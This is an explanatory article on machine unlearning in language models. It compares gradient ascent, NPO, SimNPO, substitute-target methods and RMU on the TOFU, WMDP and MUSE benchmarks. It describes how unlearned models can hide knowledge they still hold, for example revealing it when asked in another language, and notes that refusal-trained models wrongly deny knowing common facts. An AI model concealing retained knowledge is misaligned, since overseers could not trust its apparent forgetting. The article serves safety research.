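# Steering-based unlearning in language models and why it fails to isolate the targeted knowledge

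## What unlearning is and how it is judged

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget a chosen part of what it learned, without harming its other abilities or retraining it from scratch. Steering-based unlearning is a family of methods for doing this to language models. A developer briefly trains the model further on text about the unwanted subject, with a training goal that moves the model's outputs on that text, or its internal representation of it, away from what they were. These methods take little compute and do change what the model produces, but the unwanted knowledge may remain in the model, and they often damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

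Interest in unlearning began with privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still disputed. Copyright and safety are other motives. Some developers want to remove knowledge that would help a person build a weapon or attack a computer network. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think privacy is the most workable of these uses because it concerns specific, identifiable pieces of data. By contrast, a model that has lost a dangerous capability may be able to rebuild it from harmless knowledge it kept.

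### Probabilities, weights and hidden states

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026 draft), "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Models answer questions the same way. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model that can answer puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin".

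Cross-entropy loss scores these predictions against a real text. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with probability 0.44 adds 0.82 to the sum, and one with probability 0.08 adds 2.53 (the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat). A low loss means the model expected the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) likens to choosing evenly among some seven tokens at every step. At the bad end, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size.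 Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to: a rise of 0.4 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

The weights, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Hidden states are the vectors of numbers that the model computes from a particular text using those weights, one for each token at each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. Every layer then adds to that vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores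 into probabilities.

Researchers often compare the feed-forward block to a memory. Its first weight matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors, and its second holds what each detector adds to the hidden state when its pattern appears. But a fact does not necessarily have its own location, because many detectors can contribute to it and those detectors can also contribute to other facts.

A new prompt changes a model's hidden states but not its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text, changes the weights in small steps, each lowering the loss the developer has chosen.

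### The problem and its reference point

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two bodies of text. The forget set is the text or questions whose knowledge the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the text or questions that the algorithm uses to protect everything else. The ideal result is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data minus the forget set, the retraining reference. *KUDA* (2026) writes the goal as

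$$M_{\text{unlearned}}(y \mid x) \approx M_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$ in the original training data. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, add practical demands. The forgetting should carry over to paraphrases of the forget set, and the procedure should cost less than retraining. Without the second demand there would be little reason to do anything but retrain.

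Formally, the retained data are everything outside the forget set. For a large model that is trillions of tokens, so in practice the retain set is a small sample, and whatever the sample misses has no direct protection. The knowledge most at risk is adjacent knowledge, which is close in subject to the forget set but should survive. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and measures the effect on articles about medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, which it deliberately withholds from the unlearning algorithm.

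The retraining reference also determines how much forgetting is enough. A model that was never trained on biology articles can still predict them fairly well from grammar and general knowledge, so its loss on the forget set is moderate. Wybitul and colleagues train such a model and stop unlearning once the unlearned model's loss on the forget set exceeds the reference model's by a small margin. They treat any further increase as damage to the model, because by that standard there is no more biology to remove.

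Researchers often call retraining without the targeted data the "gold standard" for unlearning, though Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks. A model retrained without any document containing a certain phone number may still produce the number, because it learned how phone numbers look in general. Concepts are harder to remove. A developer can drop every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing enough data to be safe would also remove comic books and spiders. Retraining therefore provides a fairly clear reference for facts about one private person, but for "hazardous biology" somebody first has to decide which documents count.

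### Steering by training and steering at run time

The word "steering" more often names a different technique. Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, keeps the weights fixed. In the notation of *Why Steering Works* (2026), a layer that would have computed $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ computes

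$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b} + m\mathbf{v}$$

instead, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a chosen direction and $m$ its strength. Without the added vector the original model is back, unwanted knowledge included. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) belongs to the run-time family too, although its adjustment acts on the output scores, with the help of auxiliary models.

Steering-based unlearning fine-tunes a model to shift its hidden states. One well-known method, RMU, updates weights in three neighbouring layers to push the hidden states of forget-set text towards a random direction. Because the change is stored in the weights, a developer can share the model without any extra components.

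Steering and fine-tuning are mathematically similar. *Why Steering Works* shows that adding $m\mathbf{v}$ amounts to changing the layer's bias term $\mathbf{b}$, which is itself a weight. But changing the bias shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every text. Unlearning needs a selective change, and fine-tuning can in principle produce weights that shift activations on the forget set and leave them unchanged on other text.

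### Three separate questions

Judging unlearning means asking whether the model still produces the targeted knowledge, whether its weights still hold it, and what else the model lost. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the other two. Suppression means that the model stops producing knowledge that its weights still hold. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so nobody can read it out of them or restore it with a little more training. Collateral damage is the loss of any knowledge or ability that was supposed to stay.

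Researchers draw the line between suppression and removal in different places. Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for methods that take the data out before training or come with some guarantee of similarity to a retrained model, and they class most unlearning of generative models as suppression. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines three levels, from suppression to weakened knowledge to equivalence with a retrained model, and places most gradient-based methods at the first. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the mutual information between the weights and the forget set to approach zero, so that a person who studied the weights would learn almost nothing about the forget set. Even a retrained model could fail that test, since some of the forgotten text may be inferable from the retained text.

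Unlearning can look complete by one measure and fail by others. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on facts about invented authors, including Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. Suppose that after unlearning, a model asked for her genre gives "I do not know" a probability of 0.90, "historical fiction" 0.08 and "romance" 0.001 (these figures are made up for illustration). The most likely answer is always "I do not know", so the model appears to have forgotten her genre. But it still rates the right genre eighty times as likely as the wrong one, and a person with access to the probabilities could pick it out. If the same training also made the model profess ignorance about Jane Austen, it would have stopped producing the target fact while still holding it, and it would have lost answers about an author it was not meant to forget.

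Maini and colleagues warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model chooses a wrong answer although the probability of the true answer has not changed. Their experiments also produced the opposite failure, in which the model lost both the answer and the ability to write a sentence. After two passes of one unlearning method, Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, responded to a question about another invented author with half a sentence and then repeated the word "running" again and again.

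Equal probabilities for the right and wrong genres would not prove removal either, because the weights could still hold the fact in a form that no longer reaches the output. Boglioni and colleagues object to existing benchmarks because output tests cannot distinguish erasure from obfuscation. They propose measuring localisation precision, which is how well the weights an algorithm changes match the weights known to hold the target.

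### TOFU

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) makes it practical to closely approximate the retraining reference. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, working from assigned birthplaces, birth years, genres, awards and parents' professions. Because the facts are invented, a model can only have learned them from the benchmark. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two models on all 4,000 pairs. Llama-2-7B's overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning algorithm then receives 2, 10 or 20 of the authors as its forget set, and the remaining authors form the retain set. The reference is the original pretrained model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

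To compare the two models they compute a truth ratio for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat{a}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. A ratio near zero means the model strongly favours the correct answer. The made-up Montenegro figures would give a ratio of about 0.01, using only the one wrong answer and no correction for length.

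The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference, and its p-value is the "forget quality" score. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two. This does not show that the distributions are the same, because the test can miss real differences, particularly on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions.

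A second score, "model utility", measures how well the model keeps the knowledge that unlearning should leave intact. It combines three measures on each of three sets of questions: the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Each set is less closely related to the forget set than the one before, so comparing results across them can also show how far damage spreads. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

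This control makes the test artificial. A model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors from one small set of questions, in five passes of fine-tuning, whereas it learns about viruses during pretraining, from many documents that mix the topic with ordinary biology and medicine.

### WMDP and MMLU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) counts 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (an earlier version had 4,157). Specialists wrote the questions about material that borders on dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, and left out what they judged sensitive. To check that the proxy works, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two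 models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The unlearning algorithm does not use the questions. Its forget set is separate text, made up of research papers for biology and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity, so a drop in the score means that the effect has generalised beyond that text. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had assembled retain sets closer to the two subjects, but their method worked better when the retain text was plainly different from the forget text. Using Wikitext leaves neighbouring subjects with little protection.

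WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so the target is 25%, the expected score from random guessing. This is a rough substitute, because a model trained without the hazardous documents might well beat 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out options. A score of 25% is also evidence only about the model's outputs.

To check that a model keeps its other knowledge, researchers usually report its score on MMLU, the general test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real examinations. As in WMDP, each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. A successful method lowers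 the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues used, started at 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU.

The MMLU average can miss collateral damage. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a model whose accuracy in one of them fell from 60% to 25% would lose only 0.6 points overall. Li and colleagues therefore also report the subjects nearest to their targets, such as virology and computer security. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the test is "mostly knowledge-driven", so a model could also become worse at reasoning or at writing fluent prose with little effect on its score. Li and colleagues partly address this with MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies in multi-turn conversations.

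## Training losses that push outputs away from the forget set

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to unlearn a text is to train on it with the sign of the loss reversed. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it instead. If $F$ is the forget set, $x$ a prompt and $y$ its answer, gradient ascent minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

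Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each weight. Gradient ascent is meant to undo training on the forget set by raising the loss that the training lowered, but this reasoning is only loosely true. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that gradient ascent is not the inverse of the original training, and cites a proof that it systematically fails to forget in overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data.

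One step is easy to work by hand. Take a model that gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the first is the one to forget. The softmax function computes these probabilities from three scores, called logits. The gradient of $\log p_1$ with respect to the logits is $(1-0.7,\ -0.2,\ -0.1)$, so a step of size 1 against it lowers the first logit by 0.3 and raises the other two by 0.2 and 0.1. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by the exponential of its logit's change and rescale the results to sum to 1:

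$$(0.7e^{-0.3},\ 0.2e^{0.2},\ 0.1e^{0.1}) \approx (0.519,\ 0.244,\ 0.111) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.59,\ 0.28,\ 0.13).$$

The target lost about 0.11, and three quarters of that went to the runner-up. Each rival's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the next likeliest answer gains most. Three steps give about 0.24, 0.59 and 0.18, and six give 0.003, 0.95 and 0.05. By then the model is surer of the second token than it ever was of the first. (A real step changes weights, not logits directly, so this is an idealised case.)

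Lowering the probability of a model's top answer can promote another answer from the same subject. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, give the example "Harry Potter's two best friends are", after which Llama-2-7B puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". If gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Ron", the most likely answer becomes "Hermione", and the model has forgotten nothing about the books. Eldan and Russinovich also note that predicting most of the tokens in a novel takes no knowledge of its plot. When Harry says "Hello. My name is", gradient ascent on the next word mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is".

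The push also grows as the target becomes less likely. In the three-token case, the force on the target's logit is $1 - p_1$, which rises from 0.3 at the first step to 0.76 after three steps and 0.997 after six. Gradient ascent therefore pushes least on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the factor of $1/p$ in $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$. In the three-token case, $\nabla p$ shrinks about as fast as $1/p$ grows, so the push levels off near 1, but it never stops because $\log p$ has no lower limit.

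In practice, gradient ascent breaks the model, a failure that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. On TOFU's smallest forget set, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. On the larger sets, it never reached 0.05 before it plunged, and the models ended up producing gibberish. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

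### Adding a retain term

The obvious repair is to keep training on text the model should remember. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on a retain set $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta].$$

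$\lambda$ sets the weight on retention, and Maini and colleagues use 1. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes this as gradient ascent with a regularisation term. The forget term's gradient is unchanged, so it still does not shrink.

The KL-penalty variant replaces the retain loss with a comparison to the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)\right].$$

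The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. On the retained text, gradient difference rewards the model only for predicting the actual next token, while the KL penalty trains it to keep its whole distribution, including the probabilities of plausible alternatives. When Wang and colleagues tried both with a different forget loss, the KL penalty protected retained knowledge more strongly.

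Both terms mostly repair damage after the forget term has caused it. At a given position, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the logits is $p_\theta - p_{\text{orig}}$, which is zero at the start of unlearning because the two models are identical. The gradient of the ordinary retain loss is also close to zero at the start if the model already predicts the retained answers well. The forget term changes the model from the first update.

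Training on retained questions directly repairs only the knowledge it samples, though other knowledge may benefit indirectly. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain question for each forget question. Five passes over 200 forget questions require 1,000 draws from a retain set of 3,800, so at least 2,800 retained questions never appear in training.

Putting more weight on the retain loss can, surprisingly, improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight from 0 to 5 while using their own forget loss on 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without the forget set, rose as the weight went from 0 to 2 and fell at 5. They suspect that retain training preserves sentence structure, so the model writes fluent answers with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model would.

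### Making the push fade

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negative preference optimisation (NPO). It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen original model, the loss and its gradient are

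$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight $W$ for each answer. When training starts, $p_\theta = p_{\text{ref}}$, so $W = 1$ and the two methods take the same step. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer has become 10 billion times less likely than under the original model, then $(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})^\beta = (10^{-10})^{0.1} = 0.1$ and $W = 0.2/1.1 \approx 0.18$. At $10^{20}$ times less likely, $W$ is about 0.02.

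The factor of ten billion applies to the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 50 tokens, it means that each token has kept, on average, 63% of its original probability. The weight depends strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would be about 0.00002 at the same point, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, but training can keep moving the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, with forget examples that barely overlap. In that setting, the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

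On TOFU, when the forget set held 10 of the 200 authors, only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed while largely preserving model utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 12, that combination could forget 90% of the authors.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects to NPO's frozen reference model. NPO's weight on every example starts at about 1, so training begins as gradient ascent, and the paper finds that much of the loss of model utility happens in those early passes. NPO also measures progress by the distance from the original model, even though some answers were barely known to that model and need little unlearning. On TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and only 0.58 on the shorter half. The paper attributes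 this gap to effort spent on long answers that were already easy to forget.

Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference and divides by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the answer. In its usual form the loss and the weight on the gradient-ascent term are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right], \qquad W' = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + p_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

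The quantity $p_\theta^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a mean of 0.9 gets a weight of $0.95/|y|$, and one with a mean of 0.1 gets $0.18/|y|$. The weight now depends on how probable the answer is under the current model, so answers get different weights from the first training step.

Fan and colleagues checked the argument by training a small GPT-2 model on randomly generated sequences of states, some to keep and two kinds to forget. When one kind had sequences of 5 steps and the other had sequences of 20, NPO damaged the kept sequences more in forgetting the short sequences than in forgetting the long ones to the same degree. This gap was smaller with SimNPO.

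Both methods give one weight to a whole answer, although an answer mixes revealing tokens with ordinary ones. Weighted gradient ascent, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, weights each token by its own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right], \qquad w_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)^{\alpha}.$$

The algorithm treats $w_t$ as a constant when computing the gradient, which is then $\sum_t p^{\alpha-1}\nabla_\theta p$. With $\alpha = 1$, the troublesome factor of $1/p$ cancels. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for the two smaller forget sets, which gives a token with probability 0.7 a weight of 0.17 and one with probability 0.2 a weight of 0.0003. The loss therefore almost stops pushing a token's probability down by the time it reaches 0.2, which they describe as a kind of early stopping.

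The results use extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a person must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. A score of 0.8 means the first fifth of the answer is enough. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.77 on the forget set, which covered ten authors, and 0.83 on the retain set. All the methods in this comparison used a KL penalty.

| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) | Model utility |
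|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Weighted gradient ascent clearly performs best here. It looks nearly harmless when judged by the model utility score, but the model has lost over two fifths of its extraction strength on the retained authors. It also failed TOFU's test of similarity to a retrained model by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much as possible rather than to imitate a model that never saw the data, and a method can do well at one of these goals and badly at the other.

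### Supplying a substitute answer

The methods so far don't specify what the model should produce in place of the old answer. Other methods choose a replacement distribution $q$ and train the model towards it with cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to the logits is then $p_\theta - q$, which shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target. This removes the cause of collapse, but choosing $q$ remains a problem.

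Refusal is the cheapest choice. Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = -\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This loss does not directly lower the probability of the old answer once its first few words are in place. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weakness. In all six of their combinations of model and forget set, refusal training *raised* extraction strength on the forget set, so it suppressed the old answers without removing them. For Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, with two authors to forget, extraction strength rose from 0.60 to 0.85, which means the model needed about 15% of an answer to complete it instead of 40%. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite fault on other questions,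 where models trained to refuse also said they didn't know things that are common knowledge.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on safe answers, so that part of each update moves the model toward specific outputs.

Eldan and Russinovich want a less conspicuous replacement. For every token in the Harry Potter books, they try to work out what a model that had never read the books would have predicted. They cannot run such a model, so they combine two estimates of its predictions.

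The first way is to train a copy of the model further on the books, which makes it more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Tokens whose logits rise in this "reinforced" copy probably depend on the books, and the method marks them down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right).$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose in the reinforced copy. In a made-up example, "Ron" has a logit of 6 in the baseline and 9 in the reinforced copy, while "his" falls from 4 to 3.5. With $\alpha = 1$, "Ron" drops to 3 and "his" stays at 4, so "his" becomes the training target. The method fails when the baseline already gives a name such a high probability that further training barely raises its logit. If the baseline's top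 prediction is "Ron" and the reinforced copy's is "Hermione", the formula can even increase the probability of "Ron".

The second way is to replace names. GPT-4 produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms and generic equivalents, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The baseline model processes the text with these replacements, and its predictions become the training targets for the original text. Without further changes, this teaches the model to produce sentences like "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To prevent this, the algorithm skips repeat appearances of a term within a passage and lowers the probability of the generic equivalents of terms that have already appeared.

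After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to 0, and that of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57. The procedure took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. Scores on general benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.560 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. But Maini and colleagues cite later work showing that the model retained information about Harry Potter. The method also relies on distinctive vocabulary, and Eldan and Russinovich expect it to have difficulty with textbooks and other non-fiction.

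ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) uses no dictionary. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, get the substitute distribution by asking the original model to continue a text under two different introductions. One introduces the writer as an expert in the dangerous subject, the other as a novice. The target is

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{orig}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(x_t \mid c_{\text{novice}}, x_{<t})}{p_{\text{orig}}(x_t \mid c_{\text{expert}}, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

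where $c$ is the introduction and $\eta$ the strength of the change. Suppose a technical term and a vague word each have probability 0.5. After the expert introduction they have 0.6 and 0.4, and after the novice one 0.1 and 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, the target gives the technical term about 0.07 and the vague word 0.93 (again, the figures are made up). Words that an expert and a novice would use equally often keep their relative probabilities, which addresses Eldan and Russinovich's complaint about "my name is".

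The full loss adds a retain term, which matches the original model's outputs on other text, and a fluency term, which trains the model on continuations sampled from the target distribution. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.7%, close to guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU, the method that acts on hidden states, did about as well on both tests, with 30.5% and 57.5%. ELM did better on the text the model wrote about the forgotten subject, which had a perplexity of 10.9 under a separate language model, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model. The fluency term was unnecessary in the two largest models that Gandikota and colleagues tested, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters.

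Substitute targets have since become more elaborate. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model to write a target for each forget example. Each target contains a reasoning trace explaining why the question falls within the forbidden subject, followed by a coherent refusal. They train on these targets and add a loss based on gradient ascent to weaken the old answers.

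Liao and colleagues were motivated by two failures on WMDP's biology questions. A model unlearned with NPO responded to an English question with meaningless characters but revealed the knowledge when asked in Spanish. A model unlearned with gradient difference lost answers both inside and outside the targeted subject. These are individual cases, though Liao and colleagues report similar failures on other datasets. Their own method, in which the model reasons its way to a refusal, did better than earlier methods on WMDP at both forgetting and retention. But such a refusal shows only that the model has learned to recognise a forbidden subject, and it may still have the knowledge.

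### Outputs do not determine weights

All of these losses depend only on the model's output probabilities. Backpropagation computes the gradient, and training then changes each trainable weight according to how strongly that weight affects those probabilities, whether or not it stores the targeted fact.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that gradient ascent can make a token unlikely by lowering its logit or by raising the others. Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, lowering the target's logit by 5 gives the same probabilities, and so the same loss, as raising every other logit by 5. In the second case, whatever computed the target's score may be unchanged. Many different changes to the weights can produce either result, and the loss is the same for all of them.

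Wang and colleagues estimated that gradient ascent had its largest effect in the first third of Llama-2-7B's layers, which they associate with general knowledge. The effect in the final matrix, which computes the logits, also stayed large late in training. They interpret this as rescaling the outputs to lower the loss further. Neither effect looks like precise removal of the targeted facts, which concern a few invented authors.

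A developer can restrict where the model changes, but has to do so separately from the loss. ELM trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to existing weights, in the model's early layers. Gandikota and colleagues chose those layers because earlier studies had located factual knowledge in early and middle layers, and because their own tests showed less damage from training the early ones. The loss function would be the same with the adapters in other layers.

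### How the methods rank

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning attempts for each. It scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score reflects how well an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data. The paper combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, as TOFU does for its model utility score. The last column below is a plain average of the three scores, added here for comparison.

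| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Refusal answers | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

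SimNPO ranks first under both the harmonic mean and the plain average, and its forgetting score almost matches the retrained model's. Gradient difference scores 0.97 on forgetting, but more forgetting is not always better, because a model that assigns abnormally low probability to certain texts reveals that somebody tried to remove them. The harmonic mean therefore ranks it last of the eight, while the plain average would rank it second. NPO and RMU are far apart under one average and nearly tied under the other. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes produce very different orders. They also could not tune for privacy, because that requires a retrained model, so NPO's low privacy score may partly reflect which version of it they selected.

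Tuning may account for even larger disagreements. Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.79, a comfortable pass, when they used NPO to remove ten authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wang and colleagues tested NPO on the same task with a Llama 2 model of the same size, and its forget quality was many orders of magnitude too low to pass. Fan and colleagues paired NPO with an ordinary retain loss, while Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty, and other settings probably differed too. A claim that one of these methods beats another is therefore reliable only if the losing method was well tuned. The collapse of plain gradient ascent is much better established, since the Zhang, Fan and Wang groups each found it in their own experiments on TOFU.

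Fan and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books, which tests recitation of the text separately from answering questions about it. On the news articles, NPO cut the recitation score from 58 to 3, but the question-answering score fell only from 63 to 57. A model retrained without the articles scored 33 on the questions, and SimNPO scored 45. On questions about the books, SimNPO scored 0, well below the retrained model's 29.

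## Methods that push hidden states away from their old values

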